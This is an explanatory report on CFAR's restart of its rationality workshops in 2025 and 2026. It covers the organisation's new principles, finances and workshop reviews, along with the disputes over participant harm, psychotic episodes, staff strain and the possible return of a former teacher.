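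This is why CFAR no longer recruits for AI safety or asks anyone to make sacrifices on the grounds that the work will somehow help with AI risk. Salamon said that her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety" and left the details for a separate post. CFAR wants guests to come if they are interested, and to continue as long as they and others can see it doing them good.

The new rule gives CFAR quicker feedback than AI safety could, because guests can notice fairly soon whether a habit seems to be helping them. But it also makes CFAR depend more on what guests feel is working, which risks the drift Salamon warned about in 2022. "Bob", too, was happy with his internal double crux session at first. The rule may protect guests from being used for someone else's purposes, but it doesn't replace the outside test.

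Salamon also wants instructors to claim less authority. At the earlier workshops, they tried to present themselves as people with knowledge to pass on, and this was part of what they charged for. Now they are supposed to differ from guests only in having spent a lot of time testing and refining particular classes. Salamon's reason is her own rule that she shouldn't work hard to influence someone unless she works equally hard to hear them and let them change her. CFAR therefore wants staff with unusually little charisma.

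All the instructors and curriculum developers are now very part-time, whereas full-time staff used to do most of the teaching. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them. Many of the old staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and she compared their troubles to those of touring bands, who are often exhausted but have to perform anyway. She also thinks part-time staff can discuss more calmly whether CFAR should change or shut down, because most of them don't depend on it for income or a sense of purpose. The arrangement also saves money, because CFAR pays by the hour.

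When a reader asked who was in charge, Salamon said she was executive director and "the buck stops with me". She used to be uneasy about leading because she thought it meant asking people to override their own judgment. Now she tries to arrange the work so that all of it makes sense to her while each person does basically only what they care about. This is close to the telos rule of 2020, so the old objection about valuable but boring work presumably still applies.

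CFAR changed its name from "the" to "a" Center for Applied Rationality to show that it isn't trying to be the one official center for the subject. Several readers pointed out that the new name was awkward in a sentence, and CFAR soon told people to keep saying "the" where it was easier.

If CFAR can't cover its costs under these principles, Salamon plans to close it rather than return to the old approach. She argued that it is easier to keep to principles when there is a known way to quit within a few months without leaving anyone in difficulty.

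### Fees, losses and donations

In September CFAR set the fee on a sliding scale. People under 25 or earning less than $75,000 a year pay $2,000, and people without dependents who earn more than $170,000 pay $5,000. Anyone who can't afford their fee can apply for financial aid, and the old refund offer still stands. After adjusting for inflation, the top fee is about 9% lower than the old $3,900 fee was in 2012, and the lowest is little more than a third of it.

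CFAR hoped to roughly break even at these prices, but the November workshop lost about $28,400, or more than $1,100 for each of 25 places. According to CFAR, a workshop with 25 guests all paying full price would make a profit, so the losses come from empty places and discounts. CFAR expected to lose about $130,600 on four workshops in 2026, which is four times the November loss plus $17,000, presumably for hiring a site in Texas.

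The workshops were the largest item in CFAR's forecast for 2026:

| Item | Expected net cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Four workshops | $130,600 |
| Venue in Bodega Bay, California, after income from outside bookings | $85,000 |
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Curriculum development | $25,000 |
| Total | $312,600 |

CFAR put the venue's net cost at only $20,000 to $50,000 because it counted what it would save by holding its own events there. Those savings are real, but they don't bring in cash. CFAR also assumed the venue would earn $200,000 from outside bookings, though there had been few for several years.

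CFAR had about $129,000, enough for around four months, and wanted another $200,000 in donations to get comfortably to the end of 2026. Together these would have exceeded the total above by about $16,000. It set a basic fundraising target of $125,000 because it expected some matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker concerned with humanity's long-term survival. If nobody donated, CFAR could sell the venue and operate on the proceeds for a few years. It had also stopped taking applications for telos projects, which had been the core of its work after 2020.

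Salamon was also choosy about donors. She welcomed $20 donations as a friendly hello, and larger gifts from people CFAR had helped or who wanted to follow the experiment closely. She was wary of effective altruists looking for a charity that others had already shown to be efficient, because CFAR wasn't one. She was giving up the arguments that had brought in most of the old donations, and admitted CFAR had no proven plan for supporting itself without them.

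The total raised by the appeal is unclear. CFAR was still announcing workshops months later, so it evidently got through the four months its December balance would have covered.

### How the workshops went

CFAR reported on its website that the November workshop "went quite well". Salamon wrote that her main complaint, about doing things "to" guests, "looks solved". She felt relaxed around the participants, and the instructors enjoyed reading the exit surveys. She also heard more remarks than usual about how friendly rationalists are in person. She reported that Questing got the best ratings of any activity, but she gave no scores.

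Carroll had told her that they liked the participants for the first time "instead of feeling at war". When a reader found this sad, Carroll said it was an exaggeration. Carroll had always liked the participants in many ways, but had felt obliged to represent CFAR and its impressive skills, and used to hide between classes as much as possible. In November they no longer felt they were selling anything. Carroll added that their social anxiety had also eased over the years, so the changes at CFAR did not explain all of the difference.

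Staff impressions are fairly good evidence on this complaint, since it was largely about how the staff saw their guests. They are much weaker evidence about whether guests felt listened to, and hardly any evidence about whether the classes work. One full workshop and a three-day trial are also a small sample, and Salamon said CFAR would keep watching for the problem.

A participant in the Austin workshop reviewed it in February 2026 in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*. The reviewer thought the classes taught the techniques better than reading the handbook alone or with a local group. In the question substitution class, they realised they had been judging other people's happiness by imagining how they themselves would feel in the same position. Talking through research problems with instructors during Questing saved the reviewer at least 20 hours of work. They described this help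 as closer to professional advice, which they could probably have got elsewhere, but doubted they would have raised the problems in a less open setting.

The reviewer also found the classes uneven and had trouble following some of the more theoretical ones. When a reader asked which, the reviewer named "who-ness", the concept at the centre of the new curriculum. They found it much harder to grasp, suspected that it bundled several different things together, and couldn't make much use of it, though more experienced rationalists had enjoyed it. The clearest benefit came from Questing, and the practical class they praised most used ideas from ordinary psychology. The reviewer had spent a day flying from Australia and wasn't sure the trip had been worth it overall. This is one person's account, from someone who already liked the community.

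Of the four workshops CFAR planned for 2026, Austin is the only one that clearly took place. By June, CFAR was advertising another for September 30 to October 4 in the San Francisco Bay Area, with the same mix of old and new classes. It mentioned only "the two workshops we ran in late 2025/early 2026", so it had run none between January and June. CFAR doesn't seem to have published anything about whether the autumn workshop, which would have been only the second of the planned four, went ahead.

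### The problems CFAR has not solved

CFAR's staff have been open about what they don't know how to do. In September they asked readers for help getting "grounding data" for people who are tinkering with their own minds. Salamon's model was Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. People there experiment with their identities, which isn't necessarily healthy, but many of them also have to repair complicated electronics without spare parts, and the electronics either work or they don't. CFAR workshops have too little of this kind of outside test, a problem Salamon had first written about three years earlier. In December she reported only "minor progress" on making the workshops more about things in the outside world.

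She also wanted to know how to help people stay "intact", which for her included being able to keep trying hard at something, or to keep noticing that something is awful, without quickly switching to an easier state of mind. Many people in the Bay Area seemed to her abstract and "cobbled-together" compared with people in old books and films.

In December CFAR published a longer list of problems and gave the status of each. The one marked "unsolved" was that nobody could say how the workshops work. People seem to "wake up" at them and notice, for example, that they hate ironing and could pay someone else to do it, but neither they nor the staff can easily explain afterwards what happened. So CFAR can't tell whether the rationality training causes the effect, or whether something harmful comes with it.

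Salamon doesn't think the workshops are just enjoyable parties, as some people have wondered, because she and a former colleague had noticed a characteristic skill in alumni months and even years later. If the lawnmower is broken and the shops are shut, for example, most people decide that they can't mow the lawn. Alumni may decide that it isn't worth the trouble, but they usually know that they could call some gardeners and offer to rent a mower. The observation is plausible, but it came from the teachers, who had no comparison group. The Austin reviewer suggested a better check: comparing CFAR's guests with people who had gone to some other rationalist gathering, which could separate the effect of the classes from that of good company.

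Salamon also suspected that the old workshops had helped people have quick insights but had made it harder, or at least no easier, for them to exercise, work through a textbook or be happy in a steady job. She hoped the quieter tone of the new workshops would help. One commenter disputed her suspicion, saying they had used CFAR techniques for years to keep up an exercise habit. CFAR had no data that could settle the question, and in September it had also asked readers what data to collect.

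### How CFAR differs from emotional retreats

Richard, who had attended a MIRI/CFAR workshop in 2018, commented on the fundraising post that he had since come to believe emotional blocks are the main reason people make bad decisions. Many retreats now try to remove such blocks, including Art of Accomplishment, the Landmark Forum and the meditation company Jhourney. He thought CFAR had moved in the same direction and asked how it saw itself in relation to these retreats.

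Salamon answered that CFAR was betting on combining careful reasoning about which habits of thought lead to true beliefs with bringing more of the mind, including gut feelings, into awareness. She thought the retreats had found something valuable in the awareness work but were far worse than CFAR at the reasoning. Her example of combining the two was using Focusing in research.

Richard did not object to doing both, but he doubted that people could *learn* both at once. Many of the retreats' techniques work by getting people to say what they feel without first checking whether it is true. He gave the example of people so stoical that they have almost never cried, for whom learning to cry would be an important step. Most of the classes in CFAR's handbook seemed to him to push the other way. Salamon replied that good reasoners should also notice what they perceive before they check it, and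 check it afterwards. This answers him in theory, but his doubt was about what a group can learn in a few days. The Austin review is slightly relevant because it mentions that some people cried in the evening sharing circles, though those were conversations in groups of three, not classes.

They disagreed more sharply about the aim. Richard wanted somebody to "solve psychology" by combining the retreats' insights with systematic thinking. Salamon didn't want CFAR to do that, because she thought it treated people as things to fix. She would rather befriend them and build things with them. She wrote that many methods have large effects on the mind, and that the hard part is telling which effects are good.

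The rationality community had usually judged a technique by whether it helped people form accurate beliefs and reach their stated goals. Salamon still thought this had mostly worked, but that it had also set people up for burnout. CFAR has kept the focus on accurate beliefs, but in place of stated goals it now looks to what people take pride in, where their energy comes from, and a central "Self" that Salamon took from Gendlin's work on Focusing. This is a bigger change than the class list suggests, and it makes success harder to measure, because an outsider can check whether someone has reached a stated goal much more easily than whether their "Self" is more fully present. Salamon said she expected to be able to explain the new approach more coherently in about six months.

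## The dispute over whether CFAR should have resumed

Salamon acknowledged in December 2025 that not everyone who knew the old CFAR wanted its workshops back. The strongest opposition came from Duncan Sabien, who wrote in the comments under CFAR's September announcement that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. Sabien had spent three years on CFAR's staff, run its mainline workshops for about two of them and written its handbook. But he had had no dealings with CFAR since 2019, and said he couldn't confidently predict what the new workshops would be like.

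### Sabien's case against the restart

Sabien argued that a workshop makes anyone vulnerable, because people set aside their usual ways of doing things and spend days on their problems, goals and values while others suggest new ways to see them. He thought this was especially true at an isolated retreat where the instructors clearly have higher status than the guests. He believed that instructors therefore owe guests the kind of care that therapists and lawyers owe their clients.

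He had assumed that all his colleagues felt the same, but came to believe that they didn't. He said he had directly observed that certain staff members had agendas of their own, often undisclosed, and that they might put a participant's interests second, third or lower. AI safety was only one of these agendas. He said several of these people were on the staff in both 2017 and 2025, while colleagues he trusted, including Julia Galef and Dan Keys, were no longer there.

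Sabien expected CFAR to answer that the people concerned had owned up to the problem and changed. He thought some people keep finding new ways to fail at the same thing, even after fixing each earlier failure, so nobody should put much trust in their latest fix. He had heard such assurances from Salamon at several different times, and said believing them had harmed him more than once. In June 2022, a month before CFAR announced the Czech workshops, he emailed at least one of the people who worried him to say that they had repeatedly caused harm and should leave any such project to others, but he got no reply.

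Sabien thought that more than 95% of participants had no trouble of this kind. Out of about 1,800 attendances, that would leave fewer than 90, though his figure was an impression and he was there for only some of the events. Reports from happy participants can't refute his claim, because he expects nearly everyone to be happy. He made a similar point after his comment received a score of −2 from 18 voters, arguing that if a process harmed only a few people, most of the others would disagree with the complaint. That is true, but the votes don't support his claim either, since nobody knows how many of the voters had been to a workshop.

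Sabien declined to say what he had seen, because he didn't want to damage the community needlessly, and asked readers to weigh the warning by how much they trusted his judgment. One commenter objected that details would let readers judge how serious the conduct was and let CFAR respond, whereas a general warning leaves "an unanswerable miasma". Sabien replied that he was being as specific as he could, under constraints he would rather not have had. His long tenure at CFAR gives the warning some weight, but without details outsiders can't tell whether he meant a serious abuse of trust or something closer to an instructor paying extra attention to a promising recruit.

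### Salamon's reply

Salamon rejected the charge. "I did and do feel a duty of care," she wrote. When she had an aim that affected a particular participant, such as recruiting for AI safety, she generally told them. She thought that she and the other staff had always met basic standards of honesty, kindness, confidentiality and attention to participants' well-being. The mistakes she had admitted, such as narrative syncing, were about how CFAR shaped groups, and she didn't think they showed that it had wronged individuals. Another commenter said that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually just as biased as those who don't, and Salamon accepted that this might be true.

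Salamon's example of telling participants about her aims covers only part of Sabien's complaint, which was about several people and several kinds of agenda. The two also seem to mean different things by a duty of care. Sabien wanted participants' interests to come first, while Salamon thought an instructor could have other aims as long as they were honest and took reasonable care. Salamon's 2022 account gives Sabien some support by his standard, because she had promoted internal double crux partly for its power to persuade people about AI risk.

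Salamon suspected that a number of past participants had suffered subtle damage to their skills, outlook or taste, which neither they nor CFAR could easily track, and she expected some of this to continue. She also conceded that she had harmed people by trying to talk with parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. Most of these people were not mainline participants, and most badly wanted to matter to AI safety. Some felt that their lives would be worthless if they stopped working at CFAR or MIRI, so they couldn't face losing a job that most people would have quit. She thought she had become better at avoiding such harm, but accepted that not everyone had grounds to believe her.

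She hoped to make harm less frequent in four ways:

- respecting individuals more deeply
- drawing on several schools of thought
- treating guests as fellow hobbyists who bring ideas of their own
- staying out of the "emergency mode" in which she used to think about AI

She had also tested her ideas at smaller workshops, and called the new ones pilots so that CFAR could stop if the problems proved too hard. These changes are sensible, but none of those listed gives guests someone outside CFAR to complain to, and they mostly depend on Salamon and her colleagues noticing their own lapses, which Sabien doubted they could do.

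Salamon still thought it was right to reopen. She said some things at the old workshops "went badly wrong", many fell short of CFAR's hopes, and many went very well. She suspected that the workshops had been good for people overall. She also welcomed that Sabien was telling his friends and family what he thought.

### Deference in groups

Another commenter, known as Tsvi, wasn't sure how far he agreed with Sabien. He said CFAR's earlier events had often been very helpful to people, including him, but had also fairly often damaged their reasoning through the way the group worked. He also said that CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, had not done nearly enough to treat newcomers as authors of the group's story about itself.

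He linked to *Dangers of deference* (TsviBT, 2023), which explains part of the problem. TsviBT accepts that people often have good reason to rely on those who know more. But someone who adopts another person's opinion usually doesn't get the detailed knowledge behind it, so they can't use it well to guide what they do or revise it when new evidence comes in. A participant who took up AI safety work because the instructors believed in it would be in this position.

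Like Sabien, Tsvi thought CFAR had applied several patches without fixing the underlying problem. Salamon largely agreed that patching doesn't work here, and said this was more or less why the restart had taken her five years. She said Tsvi was still mostly pessimistic about her plans.

### Supporting recruits while assessing them

A former staff member defended Salamon and gave a first-hand account of the AIRCS workshops. CFAR said openly on its website that they were for recruiting to MIRI, and the staff member believed that all or most participants had a technical interview before they were invited. The staff member described the workshop as a continuation of that interview, in which staff and participants assessed each other and newcomers absorbed, to some extent, the culture of MIRI and the rationality community.

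However, about a quarter of the programme was Circling, a group practice in which people talk about their feelings towards one another in the moment. Staff also helped participants to untangle inner conflicts. An instructor could spend days in deeply personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly, in a staff meeting, not to select them. The staff member said this could feel callous, but that the team had discussed the tension at the time and handled it well overall. The staff member knew of no case in which staff had exploited or mistreated a participant. Most of the unhappy participants, and perhaps all, had felt that the workshop wasted their time.

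This answers the suspicion that AIRCS hid its purpose. It is weaker evidence that nobody was harmed, because people who hoped for a job at MIRI had a reason not to complain to the staff assessing them. The staff member acknowledged that there might be things they hadn't known about and asked for any contrary information.

### Mania and psychosis

CFAR's announcement advised people with a history of mania, hypomania (a milder form of mania) or psychosis not to come, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first. It also asked everyone to leave cannabis and other recreational drugs at home.

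A commenter called Adele found this far too casual. She argued that rationality training is largely meant to make people better at telling what is real, which people with psychosis can't do, so a good workshop should help people who are prone to psychosis. If workshops were triggering psychosis instead, she thought CFAR should have stopped everything to find out why. She also thought the main benefit of the workshops was meeting people, which an ordinary networking event could provide without the danger.

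Salamon replied that she had spent perhaps 200 hours over 15 years trying to understand the problem. People who run meditation retreats and other psychological workshops had told her that their events occasionally trigger episodes too, and she suspected that these often happen when a mind is trying to reorganise itself. Another commenter compared CFAR's techniques to Linux, an operating system that lets experts do more with a computer but can break basic functions for everyone else. The commenter added that, if the comparison holds, dealing with this risk should be a huge priority.

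Salamon also said that, of about 1,800 people who had attended events of four and a half days or longer, she knew of two who had a full-blown manic or psychotic episode at the event or shortly afterwards. One was an early participant who had experienced a milder episode a couple of years before, after reading the Sequences. The other, in about 2018, had used cannabis from another participant, without the staff's knowledge, during an exercise in trying unfamiliar things. That person may also have had an earlier, milder episode under stress.

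Two in 1,800 is one in 900, but with so few cases the true risk is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 7,400 to one in 250. The count also leaves out milder trouble. Salamon said that at perhaps one workshop in three, staff noticed warning signs such as sleeplessness in someone and encouraged them to rest, skip classes or avoid drugs. Across sixty events, that would be about twenty times.

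Salamon compared attendees with people who had committed to attend but hadn't yet done so. She knew of one person in that second group who had an episode, then cancelled and explained why. Nearly everyone who attended had first been in this group, so it was probably at least as large as the group who attended. But she didn't say how long people typically waited. If they waited months, the comparison covers a much longer period than "shortly after" a workshop, which makes the workshops look safer than they were. But staff could see what happened at a workshop and would have missed anyone who fell ill at home and cancelled without giving a reason, which makes the workshops look more dangerous. Nobody can tell which error is larger, and the difference between one case and two could easily be chance.

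Published rates don't settle the matter either, because they usually cover first diagnoses per person per year, while Salamon's figure includes people with possible earlier episodes and has no fixed time limit. If "shortly after" means within a month, the yearly rate is three times as high as if it means within three months. Such episodes are rare enough in any one month that two may well be more than chance would produce, but people who have had one episode are more likely to have another.

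Adele had wrongly inferred from the announcement that psychosis had been fairly regular at workshops, and she conceded that the numbers were lower than she had expected. Her larger complaint was about the rationality community. Salamon could recall 11 full-blown psychotic episodes there over the years. She said psychedelics or cannabis had played a part in five and not in three, and she wasn't sure about the other three. Salamon called this a convenience sample, and nobody in the discussion had a base rate to compare it with.

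Adele wanted the community to investigate each case, as doctors investigate deaths. Another commenter warned that a public inquiry would pick apart the life of someone who had just been ill. The commenter knew of people who still struggled to get grants or jobs years after a single episode. Salamon admitted that she mostly hadn't thought about how CFAR's influence might affect the rate of such episodes in the wider community. After the exchange, she made it a higher priority to keep CFAR from leading people to riskier mental techniques and the groups that promote them.

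### The toll on staff

The old workshops were also hard on the people who ran them. In CFAR's December post, Salamon wrote that the strain had scarred many working relationships, and that staff had sometimes used CFAR's techniques on one another. She thinks the techniques are fine when a person freely chooses to use them, but "iffy at best" when one person uses them to help a colleague work harder on a project the first person cares about.

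In 2022, three years before the workshops resumed, a former employee advised newcomers not to join CFAR in the hope of growing into capable instructors. The employee, who had worked there for a couple of years and left at the beginning of 2021, was responding to niplav's LessWrong question *What is Going On With CFAR?* (2022). "I think that CFAR is unusually likely to be bad for you," they wrote. They gave no details, but their warning fits Salamon's own account and the burnout that CFAR had reported in 2019.

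Part-time work should reduce some of this strain. Salamon also hopes that staff can now cope better with criticism. Between 2014 and 2020 she would "freak out" whenever a serious public discussion cast doubt on CFAR, because she believed even a small, vocal minority could destroy staff morale. In December she described Sabien's opposition in the fundraising post, partly to show that CFAR could continue a project despite open opposition.

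### Who may attend and who may teach

CFAR doesn't promise to vet its guests thoroughly. Salamon plans to turn away people who seem to have unusually bad character, but says she isn't very good at judging this and the team may not be either. She doesn't intend to be as cautious as possible, because that would also exclude people who would have been fine. In September she warned guests and alumni that some strangers are more trustworthy than others, and in December she listed full protection among the principles readers might wrongly assume CFAR held.

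She is stricter about who attends introductory workshops than about who attends some other events. She credits Michael Vassar and two unnamed friends with much of her current thinking, but wouldn't want any of them at an introductory workshop, though she might invite Vassar to an alumni reunion. Her reason is that workshop guests are used to assuming that the people around them follow ordinary rules, and she thinks some of the most original people she knows never learned to be predictable in that way.

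The most contentious decision may be whether to bring back a teacher, co-founder Michael "Valentine" Smith, which CFAR was considering in December. Seven years earlier, CFAR had announced publicly that he would have no further staff or volunteer roles, though he remained welcome among the alumni. Salamon said that she and others had worked closely with him for two years at LARC/Bramble, a CFAR spinoff, and that she found it comfortable and wholesome. She also valued his memory of CFAR's early successes and failures. The only reservation she stated was that his conversational style was more charismatic than CFAR now wanted.

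Salamon announced the idea in a fundraising post so that anyone who objected could withhold their money or urge others to do so. This was more open than reappointing him quietly, but the post linked to the old decision without discussing the reasons for it. Donors therefore had little to judge the idea by except her good experience of working with him.

### Support from former colleagues

According to Salamon, a sizable majority of the people she heard from welcomed the restart. She named two former instructors, Renshin (also known as Lauren Lee) and Adam Scholl, who had supported it publicly. One former full-time staff member wrote in the September thread that CFAR had made them confident they could keep working on their own problems, and had later taught them practical sense and how to disagree openly. Several long-term friends and former colleagues told Salamon privately that they weren't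 sure the restart was a good idea.

The supporters' experiences are probably as real as Sabien's, and both can be true if only a small minority were harmed. Salamon's majority is also only a majority of those who chose to contact her, and people who had left on bad terms may not have bothered.

One commenter had enjoyed CFAR but regretted that a workshop ten years earlier had finally got them to study how to make AI more capable, which they now thought was bad for the world. They feared that most ways of making people more effective would end up helping the AI researchers who worry least about the dangers, and they didn't know how CFAR could prevent this.
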